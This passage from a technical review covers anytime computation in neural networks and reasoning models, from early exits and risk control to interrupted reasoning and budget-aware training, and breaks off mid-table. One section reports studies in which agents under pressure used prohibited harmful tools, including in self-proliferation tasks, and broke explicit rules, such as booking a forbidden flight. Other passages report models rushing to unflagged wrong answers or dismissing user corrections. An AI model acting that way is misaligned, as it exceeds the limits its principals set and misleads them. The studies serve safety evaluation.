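Engineers can apply the same idea to neural networks by running a small model first and then larger ones. If the models take 20, 40 and 80 ms, answers are ready after 20, 60 and 140 ms. However, a larger model can be wrong where a smaller one was right, so there is no longer a guarantee that the answer to every input will stay as good or improve with more time.

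Khaled (2026), in *Pyramid MoA*, tested a system in which three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer first. If a program estimates that they have failed, it passes the question to a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy improves on average exactly when the larger model does better than the small ones on the questions it receives. This was true on all four benchmarks. On one set of programming tasks, the small models were right on 38% of the questions passed on and the larger model on 69%. But the larger model also replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

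Showing the larger model the small models' answers raised its accuracy by up to 19 percentage points when those answers were correct and lowered it by up to 18 when they were incorrect. Running the models independently stops an early mistake from spreading.

### Early-exit networks

Separate models repeat work, because each starts again from the raw input. An early-exit network avoids this, because each exit builds on the computation before it. Developers usually train all the exits together by minimising

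L = − Σ_n Σ_m w_m log p_m(y_n | x_n)

where p_m(y_n | x_n) is the probability that exit m gives to the correct class y_n of training example x_n, and w_m is the weight of that exit. The weights are usually equal. If three exits give the correct class probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the example adds 0.69 + 0.36 + 0.11 = 1.16 to the loss.

The loss is the same if the probabilities come in the order 0.9, 0.5, 0.7. This training therefore encourages every exit to be accurate but doesn't penalise an exit for being worse than the one before it.

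Jazbec, Allingham and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, tested MSDNet, a network designed for early exits, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Average accuracy rose at every exit, as did the average probability the network gave the true class. But for about 25% of the test images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 50 percentage points at some exit. For one image it was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last. For about 30% of images, the network gave the right answer at one exit and a wrong answer at a later one.

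Average accuracy can rise even when some predictions get worse. If 15 images in 100 change from wrong to right between one exit and the next, and 5 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. The network is monotonic on average, but it lacks conditional monotonicity, which requires that no image gets a worse prediction at a later exit.

### Keeping the best answer or combining them all

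Jazbec and colleagues tested two remedies that work on a network after training. Confidence caching keeps the most confident answer so far. The confidence of exit m is the highest probability it gives to any class,

C_m = max_y p_m(y | x)

and the system replaces the stored answer only if a later exit has a higher C_m. Confidence stands in for quality here, because the system doesn't know the true class.

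The other remedy, a product of experts, multiplies the exits' predictions. In its strictest form, each exit votes yes or no on every class, and a single "no" eliminates a class permanently. The remaining classes share the probability equally, so their probabilities can only rise as others drop out. If the true class survives to the last exit, its probability never falls. But the network then has to guess among the survivors, which makes it much less accurate. The practical version also uses the size of each exit's scores:

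p(y | x) = (1/Z) × Π max(f_i(x)_y, 0)^(i/M), for i from 1 to m

Here f_i(x)_y is exit i's raw score for class y, before the network converts scores into probabilities. M is the total number of exits, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative score eliminates a class, and later exits have more influence.

Suppose a network with three exits processes an image of a pedestrian. The scores in the table are invented.

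| Exit | Scores: pedestrian, cyclist, post | Latest answer | Most confident so far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, −1 | Pedestrian (71%) | Pedestrian (71%) | Pedestrian (56%) |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 3 | Post (82%) | Post (82%) | Pedestrian (67%) |
| 3 | 3, 1, 2 | Pedestrian (67%) | Post (82%) | Pedestrian (86%) |

At the second exit, the product for "pedestrian" is 2^(1/3) × 1^(2/3) = 1.26, and for "cyclist" it is 1^(1/3) × 0.5^(2/3) = 0.63. Dividing 1.26 by the total of 1.89 gives "pedestrian" a probability of 67%. "Post" has a product of zero because the first exit eliminated it, so if the object were a post, the product could never give the right answer. Caching does worse in this example because it keeps the second exit's high-confidence wrong answer even after the third exit has corrected it.

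Neither remedy reduced accuracy significantly, and the product improved it on CIFAR-100. The product almost eliminated the problem on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The probability of the true class never fell by more than 0.01 for any test image. On CIFAR-100, the network still lost a right answer on about 13% of images, down from about 30%.

The product works less well with few classes, and Jazbec and colleagues recommend caching for fewer than five. Many safety decisions, such as whether there is a gas leak, have only two. The product also tends to be underconfident at the early exits, so engineers should recalibrate its probabilities before comparing them with a threshold. Both remedies take only a few lines of code, but running every exit as the computation reaches it takes time.

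A network can satisfy conditional monotonicity and still be inaccurate, for example by giving the true class a probability of zero at every exit.

### Nested prediction sets

A network can also return a prediction set, a list of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec et al., 2023) reports that with standard methods, a class that drops out of the set at one exit can return at a later one. This is dangerous if the system has already acted on the earlier set. For example, a car might release its brakes when "pedestrian" drops out at the second exit, and the class might then return at the third.

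The sets are nested if each one lies inside the one before. A simple way to nest them is to keep only the classes that every exit so far has included, but then any exit can drop the true class. If each of ten exits independently leaves it out 5% of the time, only 60% of the final sets contain it. Real exits tend to make similar mistakes, so the loss is usually smaller.

Jazbec and colleagues instead calculate a running product for each class y:

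R_t(y) = Π p_l(y | x) / p(y | x, W_l), for l from 1 to t

The numerator is exit l's prediction averaged over many plausible values of its weights, and the denominator is its prediction for one random draw of those weights, W_l. A class stays in the set as long as its product never exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% set. If the random weights come from a distribution that already takes the true answer into account, the product for the true class averages 1 at every exit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The true class therefore stays in the set at every exit with a probability of at least 95%.

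In practice nobody knows the true answer in advance, so the method draws the weights from a distribution based only on the training data. This loses the exact guarantee. The chance of leaving out the true class is now at most

α + √(1 − e^(−K))

where K measures how much adding the true answer would change the distributions. Even a K of 0.01 raises the limit from 5% to 15%. K is likely to be small if the training set is large and the new input resembles it.

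In tests on text and images, the method always produced nested sets that contained the true answer more reliably than intersections of the standard sets. The image sets were up to about twice as large as those from standard methods. On unfamiliar inputs, the set often shrinks until it is empty, which is a useful warning. But if the model were stopped shortly before that, it would return a small set that could be mistaken for a confident prediction.

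### Risk control for early exits

Many early-exit networks stop by themselves at the first exit whose confidence reaches a threshold λ. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, used a method called risk control to set this threshold. Engineers take n examples that the network hasn't trained on and measure R̂(λ), the average extra loss from stopping early instead of running every layer. They then choose the lowest λ for which

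n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ ε

where B is the largest possible loss on one example and ε is the limit on the average extra loss. With 100 examples, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the measured extra loss must be no more than 4.05%. The difference allows for an unrepresentative sample.

The guarantee requires only that the network improve with depth on average, which most early-exit networks do. But it limits only the extra loss from stopping early, so it doesn't help a network that is inaccurate even at its last exit. It also assumes that the examples resemble the inputs the network receives in use. *Beyond Greedy Exits* addresses changing inputs with an algorithm that keeps adjusting the threshold during use, without needing correct answers.

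Risk control covers exits triggered by the network itself, which *Fast yet Safe* distinguishes from cut-offs imposed from outside. Suppose a network has two exits and processes 100 images. It stops at the first exit for the 70 images on which its confidence is high, and gets one wrong. It runs the other 30 to the end and gets three wrong. If running all 100 to the end would also give three errors, stopping early adds one error per 100 images, well within a 5% limit on added errors.

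If the deadline comes just after the first exit, the system has to return that exit's answers for the 30 uncertain images too, and 12 of those answers are wrong. The total is now 13 errors, 10 more than the full network makes, although the threshold hasn't changed. Cut-offs mainly affect difficult inputs because the easy ones have already finished. An attacker can also craft inputs that keep confidence low.

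Engineers can account for cut-offs imposed from outside the network by measuring the error rate at each exit on the inputs still running there. In the example, this error rate is 40%, so a fallback may be better than the network's answer. The ideal version of nested prediction sets would also cover these cut-offs, because its guarantee applies to all exits at once.

### Early exits in newer language models

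Early exits have become less useful for speeding up language models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with an idealised rule that stops at a layer only if its output is similar enough to the final layer's. A real system would have to run the final layer first to apply this rule, so the results show roughly the most that early exits could save. The table gives the share of layers skipped while limiting the loss of accuracy to about 5 percentage points.

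| Model | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

If an answer takes 600 ms, skipping 7.26% of the layers saves about 44 ms, and skipping 0.18% saves about 1 ms. Wei and colleagues suggest that newer training methods leave fewer redundant layers, so the prediction settles only near the last layer. Larger models generally had more potential for early exits.

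These models had no special training for early exits, though such training can improve the results. The test also measured how much time a model can save while staying accurate. At a hard deadline, a less accurate answer may still be better than none. Language models can also stop between tokens, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train them to work within a token limit.

### Choosing an exit by the time left

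Guan, Ouyang and Zhang (2026), in *UniExit*, describe a system that uses the remaining time, not confidence, to choose an exit in both image networks and language models. At each exit, it continues to the next one only if

L + Δ + S ≤ B

where L is the time used so far, Δ is the predicted time to the next exit, S is a safety margin and B is the time budget. With a budget of 50 ms, 30 ms used, a prediction of 12 ms and a margin of 5 ms, the total is 47 ms and the network continues. If the processor slows down and the prediction rises to 17 ms, the total is 52 ms and the network exits.

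Many earlier systems rely on running times measured in advance. These become inaccurate when a device changes its clock speed, for example to save power or avoid overheating. Guan and colleagues found that four such methods met most deadlines at a fixed speed but far fewer when it varied. UniExit bases its predictions on current clock speeds and load. It met over 95% of deadlines when running one model at a time.

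UniExit saves time by running only the exit where it stops. If a cut-off comes earlier than expected, the model has no stored answer to return. The method therefore suits deadlines that are given to the system in advance.

For image networks, Guan and colleagues also changed the training loss to reduce drops in confidence and changes of answer between exits. Caching and the product of experts correct the same problem after training.

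### Perception with adjustable computation

*You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2025) added up to 15 exits to YOLOv9, a network that detects objects in images. The longest wait for a new answer fell from 10 ms to 2.2 ms. Final accuracy fell only from 67.6 to 67.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the network more than doubled in size, from 39 to 85 MB. A rearranged version gave better early answers, but its final accuracy was only 65.7. In a test on batches of 128 images, the early-exit network reached the same accuracy in half the time taken by three separate models of increasing size run in sequence.

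These tests assumed a short grace period after the stop signal, in which the system could run the nearest exit. Without this period, the network must run each exit when it reaches it, and running many exits can take longer than running the network itself. On graphics processors, a program also can't cancel operations already in the queue. Engineers can divide the network into sections and check for a stop signal between sections, but a complete run then takes longer.

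Another approach adjusts the input. *CSRAP* (2025) describes a system that gives more image resolution to the objects that matter most, such as those close to the vehicle. Planning takes about 12 ms and detection 59 ms. Accuracy stayed close to normal even when 60% of the frames were missing. The system sets the resolution before detection starts, so it works like a contract algorithm and needs a fallback if detection is cut off.

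Better detection doesn't always lead to better driving decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran detectors on the same images at low and high resolution and compared the resulting actions. The extra computation made no difference in most frames. In one test, it changed the loss in 273 of 3,376. But across the datasets and driving systems they tested, 34–62% of the changes were for the worse. In one case, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the detector had missed at low resolution. The system misjudged the bus's position and chose to brake hard, although the bus was not in the car's path.

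Pham Cong and Luong found that, across 850 recorded driving scenes, using high resolution for every frame didn't reliably reduce the braking loss. Using it only for the best-chosen frames, at most a fifth of the total, would have cut the loss by 31%, but choosing them required already knowing the outcomes. Programs that chose frames in advance achieved part of this gain, but most lost their advantage once their own running time was counted.

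The study scored single decisions, not whole drives, so a later decision might have corrected some of these mistakes. Even so, an exit that detects more objects can lead to a worse action. Engineers deciding which exits a car may use at a cut-off should compare the losses from the resulting actions as well as detection accuracy.

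## What reasoning models do when cut off or hurried

A reasoning model may not have written an answer by the cut-off, so the usual remedy is to end the reasoning early and have the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how well this works. They let each model finish a problem, cut its recorded reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, added an interruption, and had the model continue from there.

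Two of their interruptions represent time pressure:

- A hard interrupt tells the model to answer now. In the milder version, the software closes the reasoning section. In the stricter version, it also writes the opening of the answer, such as the start of a block of code, so that the model has to go straight to its result.
- A soft interrupt tells the model to hurry. The software adds a sentence to the reasoning saying that the user wants an answer as soon as possible, and the model may continue to reason.

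The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which anyone can download and run. The test questions came from two easier maths sets (GSM8K and MATH-500), a difficult US maths competition (AIME) and a set of programming tasks (LiveCodeBench).

After hard interrupts, accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had completed, so on average the models behaved much like anytime algorithms. The main exception was Magistral, which sometimes did slightly better when cut off late than when it finished. On the AIME problems that needed the least reasoning, early cuts made almost no difference to the three main models. They made the most difference on problems that needed a moderate amount, because the models did poorly on those that needed the most even without an interruption. As with early exits, average accuracy can rise even though a later cut gives a worse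 answer on some problems.

### Reasoning continued in the answer

Models sometimes kept reasoning in their answers after a hard interrupt. On the competition and programming problems, this could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual when the interrupt came early. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage" and measured it by counting the tokens written after the cut. In one programming task, the model filled its code with comments in which it proposed conditions, rejected them and wrote that it was stuck. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but they take a model as long to write as any other text.

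The tests let the models finish these long answers, so a hard interrupt stops the reasoning but not the answer. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and an answer normally takes 300 tokens. A designer might end the reasoning 3 s before the deadline, but if the answer then grows to 3,000 tokens, it arrives 27 s late. The time budget therefore has to cover the longest answer the system will accept. Software must stop the model at that length and use the fallback if the answer is incomplete.

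The stricter hard interrupt usually shortened answers to maths problems but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming tasks, where the models could still reason in comments. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. On a question about three people's ages, it gave 12, then worked through the problem and gave the correct answer, 24. Software that reads the first answer would act on 12, and software that waits for the last one may miss the deadline. If the decision is a choice from a short list, such as a triage level, the software can get an answer on time by accepting only an item from that list and stopping the model there, although this doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct.

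### Abandoned reasoning

Soft interrupts did little harm on the easier maths problems. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after a request to hurry, while Magistral changed little. But on the harder problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mostly because models stopped reasoning almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", and count a case when the model's further reasoning takes up less than 1% of the space left in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. Raising the limit to 2% or lowering it to 0.5% barely changed the results, and human judgements agreed with the rule in 90% of 50 sampled cases.

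The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B abandoned its reasoning.

| Request to hurry came after | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the reasoning | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one when cut off or hurried. GPT-OSS-120B abandoned its reasoning in 52.8% of cases, compared with about 31% for the 20B version. Of the DeepSeek models tested, the larger one followed the request to hurry more closely, and its accuracy on competition problems dropped substantially when the request came early.

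One example involved a lottery with 210 possible draws. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of them win a prize and that one of those wins the grand prize, so the chance that a prizewinner has won the grand prize is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it wrote that it had everything it needed, stopped reasoning and answered 1/105. The answer set out each step neatly, with no warning that it was rushed.

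Wu and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how often models flag unfinished work. A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable warning, because more reasoning improves calibration in some models and worsens it in others. But the software that sends an interrupt has a record of it, so it can label the answer as interrupted without relying on the model, as the third clause of the output contract requires.

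A request to hurry can also make a model take longer. When the request came after 90% of the reasoning, some models wrote more in total than they would have without it, because they used tokens responding to it. The researchers could see how close each model was to finishing because they had its complete reasoning on file, but a system in use has no such record.

Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks a model to keep each reasoning step very short, did not solve these problems. With Qwen3-8B it often reduced the total length, but after a hard interrupt at 30%, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on competition maths and 6.27 times on programming. After a soft interrupt at the same point on competition maths, the model abandoned its reasoning in 13.1% of cases, compared with 3.8% without Chain of Draft.

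### New information during the reasoning

The facts can also change before a model has finished. In triage, a nurse might enter a new blood pressure reading while the model is still reasoning about the old one. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models a slightly altered problem and sending the correction partway through. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often questioned the correction and kept solving the problem as first given. When the correction came after 30% of the reasoning, a GPT-5 classifier attributed roughly 80% of the errors to this behaviour. The classifier agreed with human labels in 44 of 50 cases.

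Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning to say it had verified that the update came from the user fixed the problem on the easier maths sets, but only partly fixed it on the harder tasks. Software should add such a sentence only after it has checked the update's source, since the sentence could also make a model more willing to accept a false update.

All these tests used maths or programming problems, with one interruption at a preset point. They mainly used open-weight models, because companies that sell access to closed models generally don't let outsiders interrupt and edit the reasoning. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the researchers switched off the internal reasoning and asked the model to write its reasoning as part of its answer. The same kinds of failure appeared, but this set-up made the model much less capable than usual. Failure rates may therefore be quite different for closed models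 or for tasks like triage. The researchers did not try training models to handle interruptions.

### Games that continue while the model reasons

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a test with enforced deadlines. It has three games: crossing a busy road (Freeway), steering a growing snake towards food (Snake) and cooking with a partner (Overcooked). Each game moves on by one step after a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the game applies a default action, which is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked.

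The researchers compared three designs:

- The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, to choose an action in every step.
- The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which may think for several steps and then carries out a sequence of actions.
- AgileThinker runs a fast process and a slow one in parallel. The slow process plans continuously. Towards the end of each step, the fast process reads the latest state of the game and the slow process's unfinished reasoning, then chooses an action.

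On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The planning agent had trouble with speed instead, and its score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

A position in Snake shows how the combination helps. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself. The planning agent worked out that this food was a trap, but it was still reasoning about a position the snake had already left. In AgileThinker, the fast process used the slow one's warning and headed for safer food. Reasoning can therefore be useful before it contains an answer, as long as something else can read it and act in time.

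Cutting off the slow model by itself worked badly. When Wen and colleagues limited DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to what would fit in one step, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3. The cut usually left no usable action, so the game used the default action. A more advanced method that made the model aware of its token budget changed the length of its reasoning only slightly. The models in the hard-interrupt tests did much better, but they had no time limit for writing their answers.

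The fast process also needs enough time. With 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker did best when the fast process had about 5,000 of them in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. Scores were low when the fast process had only 500. The best allowance was close to the most tokens the fast process used when it had no limit, so engineers can estimate the allowance by measuring that maximum.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a real clock.

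| Design | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Each step in this test lasted six minutes, because DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 s per token. The results support using AgileThinker for decisions that allow minutes, but they don't show that it would work for much faster ones, such as steering a car. AgileThinker also needs access to the slow model's reasoning, which many companies hide, and running two models at once takes more computation.

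### Time-sensitive tasks in Gaia2

More reasoning can make an agent better at a task but too slow to complete it in time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, calendars and taxis. The phone's clock keeps running while the model writes. In one task, the agent messages colleagues to ask who should order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A checker tests whether the agent took the right actions within the time allowed.

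The table shows the share of tasks GPT-5 completed at three reasoning settings. "Execution" tasks require a series of actions in the right order.

| Reasoning setting | Execution tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then reran the time-sensitive tasks with the clock stopped while the model wrote. GPT-5's score at the high setting rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore do about a third of these tasks but was too slow to complete any of them in time. Most of the remaining failures had causes other than writing speed. For example, some tasks required several actions at nearly the same time, but the test software let agents take only one at a time.

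These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more capable. Even so, a designer shouldn't choose a reasoning setting based on an untimed test. Froger and colleagues recommend quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and longer reasoning only where a task needs it.

### Does time pressure change conduct?

An agent short of time might break a rule as well as make a mistake. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources). Each task came with two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, and the instructions prohibited the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule.

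Each test began without pressure. If the agent didn't use the harmful tool, it received up to 12 increasingly forceful messages. In the time-pressure version, the stated deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. The messages also threatened larger losses and came from more senior people. The score is the share of tests in which the agent used the harmful tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | Time pressure |
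|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% |

The deadline can't explain the whole increase, because every extra message gave the agent another chance to use the harmful tool. An agent with a 5% chance of using it in each round, regardless of the message, would do so in 49% of tests over 13 rounds. Five other kinds of pressure, such as financial losses and scarce resources, produced averages between 42.8% and 49.0%, so deadlines had no special effect. A fairer comparison would send 12 neutral messages while the safe tool kept failing.

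When asked directly, models said in over 99% of cases that the harmful tool was not allowed, but these answers poorly predicted whether they would use it. Agents could give up in any round, but they then received the next, more forceful message. GPT-4o gave up most often, in 52.1% of rounds across all kinds of pressure, yet it still used the harmful tool in 46.1% of tests. In a real system, an agent's refusal should trigger the fallback or a handover to a person, not another demand to finish the task.

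Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, software tools and a medical scenario. They added strict rules that conflicted with the user's goal, sometimes so completely that the agent could only refuse or break a rule. They measured the share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step. From low to high pressure, this share fell from 71.1% to 54.5% for GPT-4o and from 69.2% to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's rate of achieving the goal, whether or not it broke rules on the way, rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Having GPT-4o review its own plan for violations didn't help.

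In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight as an exception. When the researchers removed the urgent wording but left the same dead end, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available. This comparison is better evidence that urgency matters than the overall averages are, because the averages also reflect the conflict between rules and goals, but it is only one case.

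Neither study enforced its deadlines. An agent told it had an hour left got as many turns as one told it had six months. The results therefore show the effect of urgent language but not of a real cut-off, which could cause violations in a different way. Suppose an agent takes 40 s to plan and then 5 s to check its plan against the rules. If the cut-off comes after 42 s, the system has a complete but unchecked plan. It should then use the fallback unless ordinary code can finish the check in time.

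Jiang and Tang also hid urgent messages and reports of failed actions from the agent's planning component. This reduced the fall in rule-following from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. A runtime monitor can enforce a deadline without notifying the model, but the model then can't adjust its pace. A compromise would be to give the model a token limit without mentioning the consequences of being late. Neither study tested this, so engineers would need to check its effect on accuracy and conduct.

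## Training models for uncertain time limits

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning behind right answers more likely. This can favour the wrong model for a system that may have to stop early. Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to come after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and two models are right this often:

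| Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 61% |

Rewarding only the final answer favours model A, although model B is right more often on average. If the three shorter budgets remain equally likely, A overtakes B only once the full budget is available about 65% of the time.

Training on final answers also gives a model no practice at answering from unfinished reasoning. This may be one reason models keep reasoning in their answers after a hard interrupt.

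### AnytimeReasoner

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, presented a training method called AnytimeReasoner, which rewards a model at several possible cut-offs. For each maths problem, it works like this:

1. The model reasons about the problem eight separate times, using up to 8,000 tokens each time.
2. The software cuts each piece of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.
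3. At each cut, it closes the reasoning and has the model write four short answers from what it has so far.
4. A program marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the four is the score for that cut.
5. Training adjusts the reasoning using the scores at all later cuts, and adjusts the answering using the score at each cut separately.

The objective is the expected score when the budget is drawn at random:

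J = E[ Σ P_j × r(x, z_≤b_j) ], for j from 1 to m

Here x is the problem, z_≤b_j is the first b_j tokens of the reasoning, r is the expected score of an answer based on them, and P_j is the probability of budget b_j. If all budgets are equally likely, J is the "Average" column in the table above. Drawing one budget per run would give the same result on average, but scoring all four gives more information per run.

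In ordinary training, every token in a piece of reasoning gets the same credit. In AnytimeReasoner, a token's return R is the sum of P_j × r over the cuts that come after it. These returns are noisy, so the method subtracts a baseline V, which is an estimate of R that doesn't depend on the token itself. This reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the updates. If j is the number of the next cut, the baseline is

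V = (j − 1)/m × V₁ + (m − j + 1)/m × V₂

V₁ uses the scores r_i that the same piece of reasoning got at earlier cuts:

V₁ = (Σ λ^(j−i) r_i / Σ λ^(j−i)) × (P_j + … + P_m), with both sums over i from 1 to j − 1

The factor λ is below 1, so recent scores count more. V₂ is the average return from that point on across all eight pieces of reasoning. Near the start, there are few earlier scores, so the baseline relies on V₂. Later it relies more on V₁, because reasoning that has already led to a right answer will probably do so again.

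Suppose one piece of reasoning gives a wrong answer at the first cut and right answers at the other three. Across all eight, the average scores at the four cuts are 25%, 50%, 50% and 75%. With λ = 0.5 and equally likely budgets, the tokens get this much credit:

| Tokens | Answer at the next cut | Return R | Baseline V | Credit R − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
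| 2,001–4,000 | Right | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 4,001–6,000 | Right | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 6,001–8,000 | Right | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The tokens that turned the wrong answer into a right one get the most credit, and those written long afterwards get almost none.

One network usually does both the reasoning and the answering, but each has its own training objective. The answering objective always weights every cutoff point equally, even if the designer weights the reasoning objective towards long budgets. If the answering objective also favoured long budgets, the model would get little practice at answering from short reasoning.

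Qi and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. They compared their method with GRPO, a common training method that has a model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt by how far it beats the group's average. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Averaged over 32 budgets |
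|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, all budgets equally likely | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Rewarding the reasoning at every budget raised the average by 1.1 percentage points and lowered the full-budget result by only 0.2 points, a much smaller trade-off than between models A and B. The other 1.9 points of the 3.0-point average gain over GRPO came from the better baseline and from training the model to answer from unfinished reasoning.

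Penalising long reasoning, a simpler way to save tokens, also shortened it, but lowered accuracy and made training unstable. AnytimeReasoner shortened the reasoning without a penalty, because an early correct answer earns a reward at more of the points where the reasoning is cut off. Its objective is an average, though, so it doesn't guarantee conditional monotonicity.

### Changing the budgets during training

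AnytimeReasoner uses the same budgets throughout training. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, instead adjust them as the model improves. Their scheduler divides problems into groups by difficulty and draws each budget from a distribution around a mean μ. With their settings,

μ = μ₀ × (1 − 0.6ρ) + 0.3 × (1 − ρ) × 4,096

where μ₀ is the group's starting mean and ρ is the share of its problems that the model currently solves. If μ₀ is 1,500 tokens, the mean is about 2,300 for a group in which the model solves 20% of the problems and about 810 for one in which it solves 90%. The scheduler also picks problems from each group in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ), which is highest when the model solves half of them.

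The reward includes a bonus when an answer changes from wrong to right between two cuts and an equal penalty when it changes back. Over a whole piece of reasoning, these cancel out except for the score at the last cut. Their only effect is therefore to give extra weight to the longest budget, even though they appear to train for conditional monotonicity.

On a set of competition maths problems, the method with the scheduler reached 52.7% accuracy at 512 tokens, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner. At 1,024 tokens, it reached 61.5%, compared with 58.2%. The scheduler accounted for only about 0.6 points of that 3.3-point gap, and telling the model its budget accounted for 1.6. The rest came from a different baseline and the extra rewards. These results need some caution, because the paper also describes 61.5% as surpassing 62.4%.

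The model must be given its budget before it starts, as a contract algorithm must. The method therefore suits a deadline that is known in advance, while AnytimeReasoner suits one that isn't.

### Real-time reasoning training

The situation may also change while a model is reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Snake and Frogger, two games that continue while it reasons. In their tests, the game advanced after every 50 to 400 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the shortest interval would last half a second.

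The training has three parts:

- Real-time practice: the game keeps running during training. If the model hasn't chosen an action when the game advances, the game goes on without one.
- New observations: each time the game advances, the software inserts its new state into the model's unfinished reasoning. Without this, the model would see the new state only after it had acted.
- Rising time pressure: training starts with 1,600 tokens per step of the game and reduces this by the same proportion every 40 updates. To reach 50 tokens after 640 updates, each reduction leaves (50/1,600)^(40/640), or 80.5%, of the previous allowance.

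The next table shows what each part added in Snake, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row adds one part to the row above. The model was trained on some of the tasks. Another task, eating numbered food in order, appeared only in the test.

| Training | Practised tasks, 200 / 100 / 50 tokens | New task, 200 / 100 / 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
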